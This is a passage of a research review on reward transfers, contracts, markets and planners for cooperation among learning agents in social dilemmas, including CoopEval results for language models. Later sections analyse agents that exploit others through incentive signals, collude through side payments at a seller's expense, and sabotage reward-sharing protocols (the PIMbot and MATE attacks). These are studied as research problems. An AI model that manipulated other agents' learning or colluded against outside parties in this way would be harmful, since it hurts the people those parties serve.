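In larger groups, it matters who shares with whom. Let t_ij be the share of agent i's reward that goes to agent j, with t_ii the part that i keeps. Willis and colleagues look for the arrangement that lets agents keep as much as possible while still making cooperation the best choice for everyone:

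$$\text{maximise } \min_i t_{ii} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k t_{ki}\,\big[r_k(C, a_{-i}) - r_k(D, a_{-i})\big] \ge 0$$

The condition must hold for every agent i and every combination a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions, so that i never gains by defecting after the transfers. Each agent's shares must also add up to one. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the condition is −t + 2(1 − t) ≥ 0, so each agent can keep up to two thirds of its reward.

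Suppose ten agents play versions of this game in which cooperating still produces twice as much reward for others as the cooperator loses. Under equal sharing, each agent divides the reward it gives away equally among the other nine.

| Who benefits when an agent cooperates | Share kept, equal sharing | Share kept, best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | 18% | 67% |
| Everyone equally | 18% | 18% |

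When an agent's cooperation helps only one neighbour, that neighbour can provide all the incentive needed by passing on a third of its reward, regardless of group size. When the benefit is spread over everyone, each of the others gains too little to offer much in return, so they must all give up most of their reward. In between, where nearby agents benefit more than distant ones, agents need to share only with their two nearest neighbours, and the share they can keep falls towards one third as the group grows.

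The program has to check every combination of actions. On a laptop, it took 0.02 seconds with eight players and 86 seconds with 17, and the time roughly tripled with each extra player. Games such as Cleanup have no payoff table to check, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) estimates the necessary share by training agents instead. It applies this method to three environments from Melting Pot. The estimate depends on what the agents discover in training.

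Agents may also have good reasons not to sign. In Chicken, a player that expects its partner to cooperate anyway has no reason to give up part of its reward. Equal sharing also works poorly when the group needs different agents to do different things. Willis and colleagues give a three-player game in which the best outcome is for exactly two players to cooperate. Equal sharing treats all three alike, so it doesn't determine which one should defect. An unequal arrangement can, but the players must choose the defector in advance, and each player keeps only 3/11 of its reward. The Escape Room has the same problem, since some agent has to be at the door.

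### Markets for actions and shares

Agents can reach such agreements by trading. *Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of market. In an action market, an agent chooses its own move and can offer to buy a particular move from another agent. If the other agent makes that move in the same step, the buyer owes it a fixed price. In a shareholder market, agents buy and sell claims on one another's rewards, and a claim pays a fixed dividend whatever its seller does. Both markets rely on the environment to match offers, record debts and prevent cheating.

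The action market binds the buyer only for the current step. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an offer can't influence a partner choosing at the same time, so it can only reduce the buyer's reward. Any benefit has to come in later rounds or episodes, as with gifting. Schmid and colleagues report that agents with a market consistently learned to cooperate in a repeated version of the game.

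In these markets, an agent pays only when it has earned a positive reward, unless the designer lets it go into debt. No payoff is positive in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, so without debt no agent would ever make the first payment. Markets also give agents more to learn. With five agents and eight ordinary actions, an agent that can make one offer at a time has 8 + 4 × 8 × 8 = 264 choices in the action market, compared with 80 in the shareholder market.

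Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, tested several ways of sharing in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs:

| Rule | Combined reward per round after training |
|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 |
| The environment always splits rewards equally | −2 |
| Agents choose at every step whether to share | −4 |
| Agents trade shares of 50% | −2 |
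| Agents trade shares of 10% | −2 |

When agents could choose at every step whether to share rewards, they shared only if both chose to. Against a partner that cooperates and offers to share, an agent gets −1 by doing the same and 0 by defecting and keeping its reward, so sharing broke down. Trading also required both agents to agree, but a completed trade stayed in force until both agreed to reverse it, so an agent could not sell half its reward and then take it back just before defecting. This is probably why trading succeeded and choosing at every step did not, although the agents learned slowly and at first drifted into mutual defection. With trades of 10%, they ended up keeping about 40% of their own reward, well below the two thirds that the game allows.

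*History Matters* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a simpler game, where two Q-learning agents take turns having a chance to help each other. The agents cooperated fully with money transfers, but neither helped without them.

### Planners outside the game

A designer can add a planner that sets rewards for all the agents instead of leaving them to reach an agreement. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) introduced a planner that observes the players' actions, gives out rewards and punishments, and learns from their predicted effect on the players' policies.

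The calculation resembles LIO's, except that the planner counts everyone's environment reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner therefore keeps raising the reward for cooperating until the players learn to cooperate, as an intrinsic reward trained on the collective return does.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how a planner's incentives changed over 4,000 episodes of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Once the players usually cooperated, the planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on punishing defection, which let it intervene less often because defection was rare. The work also studies a revenue-neutral planner, which can't add reward overall. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this planner could take 1.5 from a lone defector and give it to the cooperator, the same transfer the contract makes, but without either player's consent.

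Baumann and colleagues also switched the planner off after training. Cooperation lasted in some games but needed continued intervention in others, although the necessary incentives shrank over time. The payoffs suggest a reason for this difference. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in a Stag Hunt, so a planner may only need to get the players there, whereas in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is again better by 1 as soon as the incentives stop.

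Later designers work with more complex learners. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains its planner on simulated deep reinforcement learning agents, using the gradient through their learning. It gives up the exact solutions of older economic models, many of which assumed linear costs or a single round. *IQ-Flow* (2023) needs neither the agents' parameters nor a model of how they learn. It uses recorded experience to estimate how well policies would do, including untried ones. It outperformed an earlier incentive designer in sequential social dilemmas.

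A planner may also have interests of its own. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a principal sets a payment for each possible action before a learning agent acts, and pays out of its own reward. One example is an insurer that offers its client discounts on certain contracts. The arrangement gives the principal no incentive to consider people outside it.

These arrangements differ in what they demand of whoever runs them:

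| Arrangement | Authority | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Formal contract | Move reward once everyone has agreed | States and actions, or enough to tell who deviated |
| Reward-sharing commitment | Collect and pass on a fixed share | Every agent's reward |
| Action market | Match offers and collect debts | Actions, offers and each agent's balance |
| Outside planner | Change anyone's reward without consent | Actions, and usually how the agents learn |

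The planner needs the most power, so its success depends heavily on whose interests it serves. An agent can refuse the other arrangements, which protects it from a bad deal but also lets it block a good one.

### Contracts compared with other mechanisms

Most of these experiments test one arrangement with agents built for it. Tewolde and colleagues argue that this makes comparison difficult, since it is unclear what "the same" agent would be under a different mechanism. A language model can read the rules of any game, so their benchmark, CoopEval, puts the same six models through several mechanisms:

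- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent history. In one version they also see the history of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. It might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.
- **Contracts.** Each player proposes a payment for every action. The players vote on the proposals, and the winning contract takes effect only if they all sign it.

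Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, ran every combination of models three times, and collected over 50,000 decisions. The models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third, the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who may keep the proceeds. In the fourth, the Traveler's Dilemma, each of two sellers can gain by undercutting the other. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

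| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, longer history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

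Contracts had the highest average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. The two were almost level in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition did best in the Trust Game. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. In that simulation, contracts, mediation and repetition all reached at least 0.99. Much of the original difference therefore came from weaker models that handled some mechanisms badly.

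An advantage of contracts is that one competent proposal can be enough to produce cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, as did 94% in the public goods game. A player that has signed such a contract only has to compare two payoffs, whereas under repetition or reputation it must also judge how others will react in later rounds.

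A group can score well under contracts while some of its members do badly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Both averages varied widely between repetitions, but they show that agents can sign contracts that leave them worse off.

CoopEval is limited evidence about agents that learn from reward, because its models read the payoffs and the contract in plain language and could reason about them before their first move. A reinforcement learner has to discover a contract's value by playing under it, and Christoffersen and colleagues developed MOCA because of this difficulty. CoopEval's simulated population doesn't test this kind of learning either, since it changes how common each model is without training any of them. The results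 for play after signing are the most likely to carry over to reinforcement learners, because a contract that makes cooperation the better choice against any partner also points an independent learner's policy gradient towards cooperation.

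## When reward-givers pursue their own interest

A contract takes effect only when everyone signs it, but in most other payment schemes one agent decides what to send and the other learns from what it receives. Even if the recipient gets exactly what the giver announced, the giver may use incentives only to raise its own environment reward, which may or may not help the group.

Yang and colleagues paired an ordinary policy-gradient learner with a LIO agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A LIO agent learns which incentives to give from how they change the recipient's behaviour. The ordinary learner could receive incentives but not send them. It learned to cooperate while the LIO agent defected, and their joint environment reward settled near −3 per round, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection.

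The payoffs explain the result. The LIO agent gains 2 when its partner cooperates, so it learns to reward cooperation. It also gains 1 by defecting, and no one rewards it for cooperating instead. Its partner would gain 2 if the LIO agent cooperated, so the partner could give it a reward larger than 1 and still benefit, but the partner has no way to give rewards.

### A payment or a training signal

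Whether the LIO agent exploited its partner depends on what an incentive is worth outside training. If the incentive is money, it passes from the giver to the recipient's owner, who can spend it. If it is only a number in the recipient's update, the giver loses nothing and the recipient's owner gains nothing. The table shows what each side ends up with per round.

| Outcome | LIO agent | Ordinary learner | Sum |
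|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect, no incentive | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Learner cooperates for a signal of any size | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Learner cooperates for a payment of 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Learner cooperates for a payment of 2.9 | −2.9 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Both cooperate, no incentive | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the giver transfers some of its own reward in exchange for the recipient's cooperation, any amount between 1 and 2 leaves both agents better off than mutual defection, and 1.5 splits the gain equally. The outcome is still inefficient, because the transfer only moves reward between the agents, and their combined reward remains 1 lower than if both had cooperated.

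When the incentive is a signal, it makes the learner act against its own interest. With a signal of 1.5, the learner's total reward rises from −2 to −1.5, but its environment reward falls from −2 to −3. Without incentives, a learner can get at least −2 by defecting, whatever its partner does, and the signal trains it to give up that guarantee.

The settings in this experiment fit the second reading. Yang and colleagues set the penalty for giving to zero and capped incentives at 3, so the LIO agent had no reason to stay below 2, the most its partner's cooperation was worth to it. They also note that recipients in LIO can't reject an incentive, and they leave open how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

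Real payments wouldn't automatically protect the recipient either. In the Escape Room, for example, once the lever agent explored less, it kept pulling the lever for a reward smaller than the penalty for pulling it.

### What selfish owners would pay

*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) treats rewards between agents as actual payments. Each user has a learning agent and chooses its payment policy, which sets how much it pays the other agents for each combination of actions. The policy stays fixed while the agents learn, and every payment comes out of the payer's own reward. The agents are no-regret learners, meaning that over time each does at least as well on average as if it had always played its best single action.

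Kolumbus and colleagues study a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which, without payments, both agents defect and get ⅓ each. If one user has its agent pay slightly more than ⅓ for cooperation, the other agent learns to cooperate while the payer keeps defecting. The payer then gets just under 1⅔ and the recipient just over ⅓. They show that this is very nearly an equilibrium between the users. Both users are better off than without payments, but the payer gets almost all of the gain.

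The same thing happens with the payoffs used here if one agent transfers slightly more than 1 in reward to the other. The giver ends just below −1 and the recipient just above −2. Their joint environment reward is −3, as in the LIO experiment, but this time the recipient isn't worse off than under mutual defection.

The combined payoff can also depend on who pays. The game in the paper is asymmetric, and if the other user pays, the combined payoff is 1 instead of 2. For symmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas, Kolumbus and colleagues prove that payments guarantee at least half of the best possible combined payoff. There is no such guarantee without payments.

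The two parties to a payment can also gain at someone else's expense. Suppose two agents bid repeatedly in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, and the item is worth 1 to one bidder and 0.5 to the other. Without payments between the bidders, the high-value bidder ends up winning at a price of about 0.5 for a broad class of learning agents. With payments, the high-value bidder does best by giving the low-value bidder 0.25 whenever the latter bids zero. The high-value bidder's average gain then rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, and the low-value bidder's from 0 to 0.25, while the seller's revenue falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. The bidder that values the item less also wins about 18% of the auctions. In simulations of 100,000 auctions, the agents' bids closely matched these predictions.

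In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the bidder who values the item most can pay each rival a tiny amount to bid zero. That bidder then gets the item free, and the seller receives nothing. Self-interested payments can therefore benefit everyone who sends or receives them while harming a party outside the exchange. A designer who measures only the bidders' rewards would count this collusion as successful cooperation.

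### When both sides can make promises

Only one agent could give rewards in the LIO experiment, so an obvious remedy is to let both agents give them. Two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but giving incentives does not reduce their own rewards. When giving does reduce the giver's reward, whether the remedy works depends on the game.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study players who, before a single round, can make binding promises about what they will pay each other for each combination of actions. Promises are free to make, everyone knows the payoffs, and a third party enforces the promises. Many economists would expect the players to reach the best joint outcome under these conditions, based on Ronald Coase's argument that costless bargaining leads to efficiency.

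Their example is a public good. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of two players, the second is worth another 3 to each, and contributing costs 5:

| | Other contributes | Other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Don't contribute** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises to pay the other player 2 for contributing, neither gains by holding back, and both could contribute and get 2 each. But either player can do better by changing its promises. It first promises to hand back anything the other pays it, which cancels the other's promises. It then offers slightly more than 1 for the other's contribution and contributes nothing itself. The other player contributes, because doing so now gives it slightly more than 0, and the first player gets almost 3.

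Each player can secure almost 3 in this way, but the best joint outcome is worth only 4, so no division of it can satisfy both. A player can promise less for the other's contribution if it doesn't contribute itself, because contributing lowers the other player's payoff by 1 if that player is the only contributor and by 2 if it is the second. Each player therefore prefers to reward the other for contributing rather than contribute itself, and uses its promises to manipulate the other instead of reaching the best joint outcome.

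In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does. A player that buys its partner's cooperation and then defects gets almost 0 − 1 = −1, which is no more than mutual cooperation gives. Promises can therefore keep both players cooperating. For instance, each could promise to pay 1.5 if it defects against a cooperator, which recreates the fine in the formal contract. But if a lone defector got any more than 0, mutual cooperation would no longer be stable. With a payoff of 0.5, for example, buying cooperation and defecting would give almost −0.5.

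A limit on payments can also upset the balance. Kolumbus and colleagues use one in their second-price auction, where the high bidder promises to pay its rivals the maximum if it ever changes its bid. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could likewise promise to pay its partner the maximum whenever the player itself cooperates. The partner could offset that promise but would have nothing left to buy cooperation with, so it might have to accept being the one paid to cooperate. The joint reward would then be −3 again.

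Promises are more likely to work when there are more than two players. A player can cancel the promises others make to it, but not the promises they make to one another, so those remaining promises can sustain an efficient outcome. But worse outcomes are still possible, and the players still have to settle on the right set of promises.

Outcomes also depend on the rules for making offers. Jackson and Wilkie note that earlier studies found efficient outcomes when players could only promise to match each other's contributions, but that this result can fail once players can make other promises. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that two players can sustain more efficient outcomes of a certain kind by taking turns making offers than by making them simultaneously. Where unrestricted promises fail, Jackson and Wilkie expect institutions to emerge that limit the promises allowed or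 bind everyone to a third party's decision. Both the early draft and the journal version, *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), apply the analysis to competing firms and shared resources.

These results describe players who can work out the consequences of every promise. Learning agents might miss a profitable deviation and keep cooperating, or they might never find the promises that support cooperation. The theory shows where self-interest and efficiency conflict, but not how often a particular learning algorithm will encounter that conflict.

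### Who pays for the incentives

When cooperation benefits several agents, each would rather let another agent pay for it. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, published in August 2026, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) model this free-rider problem in a population with four fixed strategies. Plain cooperators always cooperate and defectors always defect. Punishers cooperate and pay ε_P to fine each defector they meet. Rewarders cooperate and pay ε_R to reward each cooperator they meet. If y is the share of defectors, the average payoffs Π satisfy

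$$\Pi_{\text{punisher}} = \Pi_{\text{cooperator}} - \varepsilon_P\, y, \qquad \Pi_{\text{rewarder}} = \Pi_{\text{cooperator}} - \varepsilon_R\,(1-y)$$

Plain cooperators get the same protection and rewards as agents that punish or reward others, but they give up no payoff to provide them. If punishing a defector and rewarding a cooperator each reduce the provider's payoff by 0.5, and a fifth of the population defects, a punisher earns 0.1 less than a plain cooperator and a rewarder earns 0.4 less. As defection disappears, the punisher's loss falls to zero and the rewarder's rises to 0.5.

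Punishment can also decline when it is free. Without defectors, punishers and plain cooperators earn the same, so the number of punishers can drift down until defectors can return. Dong and colleagues derived almost the same disadvantage for punishing among policy-gradient learners in their ten-agent public goods game. The learning signal for punishing is weaker than the signal for only contributing by the cost of a fine times the expected number of defectors.

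They also tried having punishers fine contributors who didn't punish. This removed the advantage of free-riding and made stable cooperation possible, although only one of three plotted runs reached it. The designers fixed the rule for punishing non-punishers in this game. If agents had to learn that rule, they could free-ride on it as well.

Nguyen and colleagues then added an institution that can pay or fine agents according to their strategy. They simulated 10,000 players on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours and tended to copy neighbours that earned more. Paying plain cooperators did no better than having no institution. Paying the punishers and rewarders worked best, provided that their incentives had a low enough cost and a large enough effect. At a cost of 0.6, cooperation survived under several of these policies when the incentive was 3, but fell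 almost to zero under every policy when it was 1 or less. Among the fines, only those on defectors consistently helped. Fining punishers and rewarders removed the incentives that had supported cooperation.

Peer punishment raised cooperation the most, but peer reward was better for the population's total payoff. A reward raises that total when the recipient gains more than the giver pays, whereas a fine leaves both sides worse off. This comparison assumes that rewards and fines are real payments, since fines used only as training signals don't reduce the total.

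The agents in this model copy successful neighbours and never learn when to reward or punish, so the model can't show what reinforcement learners would do. But together with Dong and colleagues' result, it suggests that the free-rider problem doesn't depend on a particular learning algorithm.

### Recipients with hidden rewards

The givers discussed so far know how much reward the recipient gives up by cooperating. An agent owned by another company may keep that figure private. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) study a giver that sees only its own past offers and the recipient's choices. The recipient doesn't know its own rewards at first either, and learns them by repeatedly choosing from a fixed set of options. One of their examples is a utility company that pays another firm to reserve battery storage for the grid.

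The reward-giver can still learn from the recipient's choices. If a recipient in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects when offered 0.8 and cooperates when offered 1.2, it probably gives up between 0.8 and 1.2 in reward by cooperating. A recipient that is still learning sometimes chooses wrongly, so a single choice is weak evidence. In Dogan and colleagues' method, the reward-giver estimates the recipient's rewards by fitting the whole history of offers and choices as closely as possible. It usually makes the offer that looks best under these estimates, but sometimes tries another to learn more.

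They prove that the estimates become accurate and that the payer's regret, the total reward it loses compared with a payer that knew all the expected rewards from the start, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero. The proof holds for any learning algorithm the recipient uses, as long as the recipient doesn't choose the wrong option too often.

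This limit excludes some strategic behaviour. The recipient in their model doesn't know the payer's rewards or try to learn them. A more sophisticated recipient could refuse 1.2 and hold out for 1.9, since its cooperation is worth 2 to the payer. If the payer gives in, the recipient gets 0.9 more than its true cost, which economists call an information rent. An ordinary policy-gradient learner is easy to influence and bargains poorly, because it becomes more cooperative whenever the payment exceeds 1 instead of holding out for more.

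Learning hidden rewards can also be expensive. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) considers a payer that uses payments to learn the hidden rewards of several no-regret learners. In one of its constructed games, one agent has an action that reduces all the other agents' rewards to zero. The payer can learn nothing about the others while that agent uses this action, so it must pay the agent 1 per round to choose another. The total payment then grows with the number of rounds the payer needs to learn the others' rewards.

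### Owners who mislead their own agents

A user can gain an information rent by giving an ordinary agent false goals, without building a sophisticated one. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who report their preferences to no-regret learners that then play on their behalf. A user can sometimes gain by misreporting, even though the agent tries to maximise what the user reports, because the other agents adapt to its behaviour.

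In one example, two firms each use an agent to choose how much of the same product to make. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs ½ to make. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each agent learns to produce ⅙ and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is only ⅜, that agent produces more and its rival learns to produce less, which raises the first firm's profit, at its true cost, to 1/32. The other firm has the same incentive, so in equilibrium both report a cost of ⅖, each agent produces ⅕, and each firm earns only 1/50. The firms therefore face a social dilemma in choosing what cost to report, in addition to the one their agents face in choosing output.

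Misreporting doesn't always hurt. In another of their games, one player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and gets a payoff of 2 when both report truthfully. When both misreport, that player's payoff approaches 3 and the other's approaches 4, and both do better than with truthful reports.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma without payments, an owner gains nothing by misreporting. It could make its agent cooperate, but the other agent would still defect. Payments, which Kolumbus and Nisan don't consider, would give the recipient's owner a reason to lie. If the owner tells its agent that cooperating costs 1.9 instead of 1, the agent ignores any payment below 1.9, and a payer that discovers this should offer slightly more. The recipient's owner then ends up near −1.1 and the payer near −1.9, almost the reverse of the outcome when the payer offers just over 1. If the owner claims a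 cost above 2, the payer does better by offering nothing, and both return to −2.

The payer therefore has the advantage against a simple learner with known costs, but loses it when the recipient or its owner can hide those costs convincingly. In both cases the two sides are bargaining over the same gain, and they may lose it by asking for too much.

### The risk of manipulation

Chelărescu argues that letting agents change one another's rewards gives them unprecedented access to one another's learning. An agent might adopt a policy against its own interest without recognising the manipulation. Most of the research reviewed in 2021 used groups of identical or very similar agents, so it couldn't show what would happen if one agent competed with the others but could still reward them. Chelărescu adds that an agent might be more willing to deceive others if it considers its compensation unfair.

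If incentives are only signals, the LIO experiment supports the central worry. The reward channel led the ordinary learner to adopt a policy that gave it −3, although it could have secured at least −2 by defecting. Opponent shaping through actions can also exploit a learner, but less severely in this game, where M-FOS left an ordinary learner with −1.88.

The evidence doesn't show that this is deception. The LIO agent finds the incentives that make its partner cooperate, though it sends no false message and doesn't conceal those incentives. The learner isn't misled about the size of its reward, but its designer has set it to treat an incentive as equal in value to environment reward. If the two aren't equally valuable, the design is at fault, and an agent could end up worse off even when nobody intends to exploit it.

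Self-interested reward-giving can also benefit both agents. Two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation, which is better for both than what either could secure alone. In the model of Kolumbus and colleagues, selfish payments leave both users better off than mutual defection. The strongest case for concern is when one agent can send incentives at no loss to itself and the other can neither refuse them nor send its own. It is unknown how common that situation would be outside a laboratory.

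### An experiment to settle the question

The most useful next step would be to repeat the LIO experiment with incentives that have real value. Each agent would have an account from which it could pay the other, and the balance would count towards its final score. The giver would train on its environment reward minus what it paid, and would look ahead over many of the recipient's updates so that it didn't stop paying too early. Matched runs would use free signals, as in the original experiment.

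Researchers could then change one condition at a time. They could let the recipient reject incentives or pay the giver in return, hide the recipient's cost of cooperating, or let the recipient's owner misreport that cost. A larger version would add agents that benefit from cooperation without paying for it. Training should continue well after the agents stop exploring, because the underpayment in the Escape Room appeared only then.

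The benchmark for each agent's return, which includes real payments but not signals, is the −2 it would get from mutual defection. If the recipient regularly ends below −2, the giver has exploited it. If both agents end above −2 but their joint environment reward stays near −3, payments are compensating the recipient without producing full cooperation. If the joint environment reward approaches −2 even when costs are private and both sides bargain, self-interest would be enough to produce cooperation in this game. The same test would be harder to pass in the public goods example, because each player can gain by breaking the promises that support the best outcome.

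## False rewards, broken protocols and interference

The LIO agent that exploited its partner sent exactly the rewards that its training method produced. Agents can do more damage by sending rewards unrelated to anyone's behaviour, misreporting their own rewards, staying silent when a protocol requires a message, or refusing to do their part of the task. In a 2021 review, Chelărescu called the misuse of an agent's incentive function an open problem and warned that other agents might not notice it. Most of the evidence since then comes from attack experiments on LIO, a test of rule-breaking in MATE, and a theoretical analysis of DRIVE.

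### Four attacks on LIO agents

For *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo and colleagues placed one adversary among LIO agents. The agents controlled robots in a simulator and played the Escape Room and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten runs in each environment. The adversary used one of four manipulations:

- **Ignoring incentives.** It trains on its environment reward alone but still sends incentives as a LIO agent would.
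- **Sending a constant reward.** It sends the others 50, whatever they do.
- **Refusing to act.** It stays at the start.
- **Minimising reward.** It reverses its policy update, so it learns the actions that bring it the lowest total reward.

The group learned faster when one agent, the adversary, ignored incentives. Two agents converged after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000, and four agents, two of whom had to pull the lever, converged after 10,500 instead of 14,000. The adversary always heads for the door, which probably helped by settling the roles. Two ordinary LIO agents can each reward the other for pulling the lever, so they have to work out who will do it.

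The adversary took most of the benefit and consistently earned more than the other agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it reached the highest individual reward, 0, which leaves its partner with −3. The same split occurred when only one LIO agent could send incentives.

In the Escape Room, refusing to act and minimising reward each cut the success rate to zero when the task needed every agent, as it did with two agents and one lever-puller, and with four agents and three lever-pullers. With four agents and two lever-pullers, one agent was spare, and the other three still escaped. In general, with N agents and M lever-pullers, escape remains possible if up to N − M − 1 agents drop out. However, the collective return can fall even when the agents escape. With four agents and two lever-pullers, the highest collective return is 18 if all four take part, but 8 if one stays at the start.

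An agent that minimises its own reward doesn't always harm the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without incentives, it would cooperate, which lowers its own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. If its partner then offered it a reward of more than 1 for cooperating, it would defect. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more direct saboteur, which receives a large reward at the last step if the other agents fail their task and doesn't need to know their reward function.

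### Why a constant reward does harm

When the adversary sent a constant reward of 50, the other agents had some success while exploring during the first 1,800 episodes, and then their success rate dropped sharply. Nikkhoo and colleagues argue that the constant is so much larger than every other reward that the recipient's total hardly depends on its actions, so its policy gradient becomes zero and it stops learning and exploring.

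This explanation is wrong for episodes of fixed length. A large constant makes the differences between actions small compared with the total, but the gradient depends on the differences themselves, which stay the same. If an agent receives an extra C at every step until step T, its return from step t rises by the same amount B_t whatever action it takes, and

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\, B_t\Big] = 0, \qquad B_t = C\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-t})$$

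The expectation is zero because the action probabilities add up to one, so raising one must lower at least one other. The constant therefore leaves the expected update unchanged.

It can make individual updates much noisier, though. The basic update that Yang and colleagues define for LIO uses the raw return, with no baseline. Suppose a recipient in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates half the time, its partner defects, and its policy has one parameter, the log-odds of cooperating. The update, before multiplying by the step size, is then half the reward after cooperating and minus half the reward after defecting:

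| | After cooperating | After defecting | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added reward | −1.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Constant of 50 | 23.5 | −24 | −0.25 | 23.75 |

The average update still points towards defection just as strongly, but the noise is 19 times as large, so the agent would need 361 times as many episodes to estimate the direction equally well. With the constant, every update also makes the action just taken more likely, so the agent can get stuck in whatever it happened to do early in training. To an observer, it would seem to have stopped exploring, as Nikkhoo and colleagues describe.

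A baseline removes most of this noise. Altmann and colleagues prove that a constant added to every reward cancels if each agent rescales its returns to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They assume the constant adds the same amount to the return at every step, which is only approximately true. In a 150-round game with a discount factor of 0.95, a constant of 1 adds about 20 to the return from the first round but only 1 to the return from the last. Subtracting a separate average for each step would remove the constant completely.

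A baseline does not help if agents can change the length of the episode. In the Escape Room, an agent that receives 50 per step gets 60 if it leaves at once and 250 if nobody leaves during the five steps. It would get the most, 260, by leaving on the fifth step, but it can't do this reliably if it doesn't know which step it is on. If it must either leave at once or never leave, staying is better for any constant reward above 2.5 per step. A recipient at the lever has a similar reason not to open the door for anyone else.

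The constant also replaces the payments the adversary would otherwise have made. With only two agents, no other agent can reward the recipient for pulling the lever, so cooperation might have failed even if the adversary had sent nothing.

Prolonging the episode is probably the more serious effect in the Escape Room, because it changes which action is best, and more data won't correct that. The experiment can't show how much each effect contributed. To separate them, researchers could compare a constant of 50 with a constant of zero, each with and without a baseline, in episodes that can end early and in episodes that always last five steps. In the fixed-length episodes with a baseline for each step, a constant of 50 should do no more harm than a constant of zero.

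### Agents that break the MATE protocol

Agents can also cheat by breaking the protocol for exchanging rewards. In MATE, an agent that is doing at least as well as expected sends its neighbours a token, which they accept or reject. Phan and colleagues tested the effect of one agent breaking these rules. The agent either ignored the replies to its tokens, sent no tokens but still answered other agents, or dropped out of the exchange and learned from its environment reward alone.

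In the Coin game with four players, all three deviations reduced cooperation, though the group still did better than ordinary learners. Dropping out did the most harm and ignoring replies did the least. The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma suggest a reason for this order. The table shows how much an honest agent's total reward changes if it cooperates instead of defecting, with a token of 1:

| What the other agent does in the protocol | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
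|---|---|---|
| Follows it | +2 | 0 |
| Ignores replies | +2 | 0 |
| Sends no tokens | +1 | −1 |
| Drops out | −1 | −1 |

An agent that ignores replies still sends tokens, so its partner has the same reasons to cooperate as before. If it stops sending tokens, the game becomes a Stag Hunt for its partner, and if it drops out, the original dilemma returns.

The least disruptive deviation may not be the least harmful to the honest agent. At this token value, an agent that ignores replies has no incentive to cooperate, because its total reward is the same whether it cooperates or defects. If it defects, its partner may keep cooperating and receive an environment reward of −3. A measure of how often agents cooperate would count the partner's behaviour as a success.

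In Harvest with twelve players, none of the three deviations made a noticeable difference. Phan and colleagues attribute this to local communication, since Harvest agents exchange tokens only with those they can see, while Coin agents exchange them with everyone. But the deviating agent was also one of twelve in Harvest and one of four in Coin, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of local communication from that of group size. No agent in these tests lied, for instance by rejecting every token it received or by sending tokens while doing badly.

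### Lost messages

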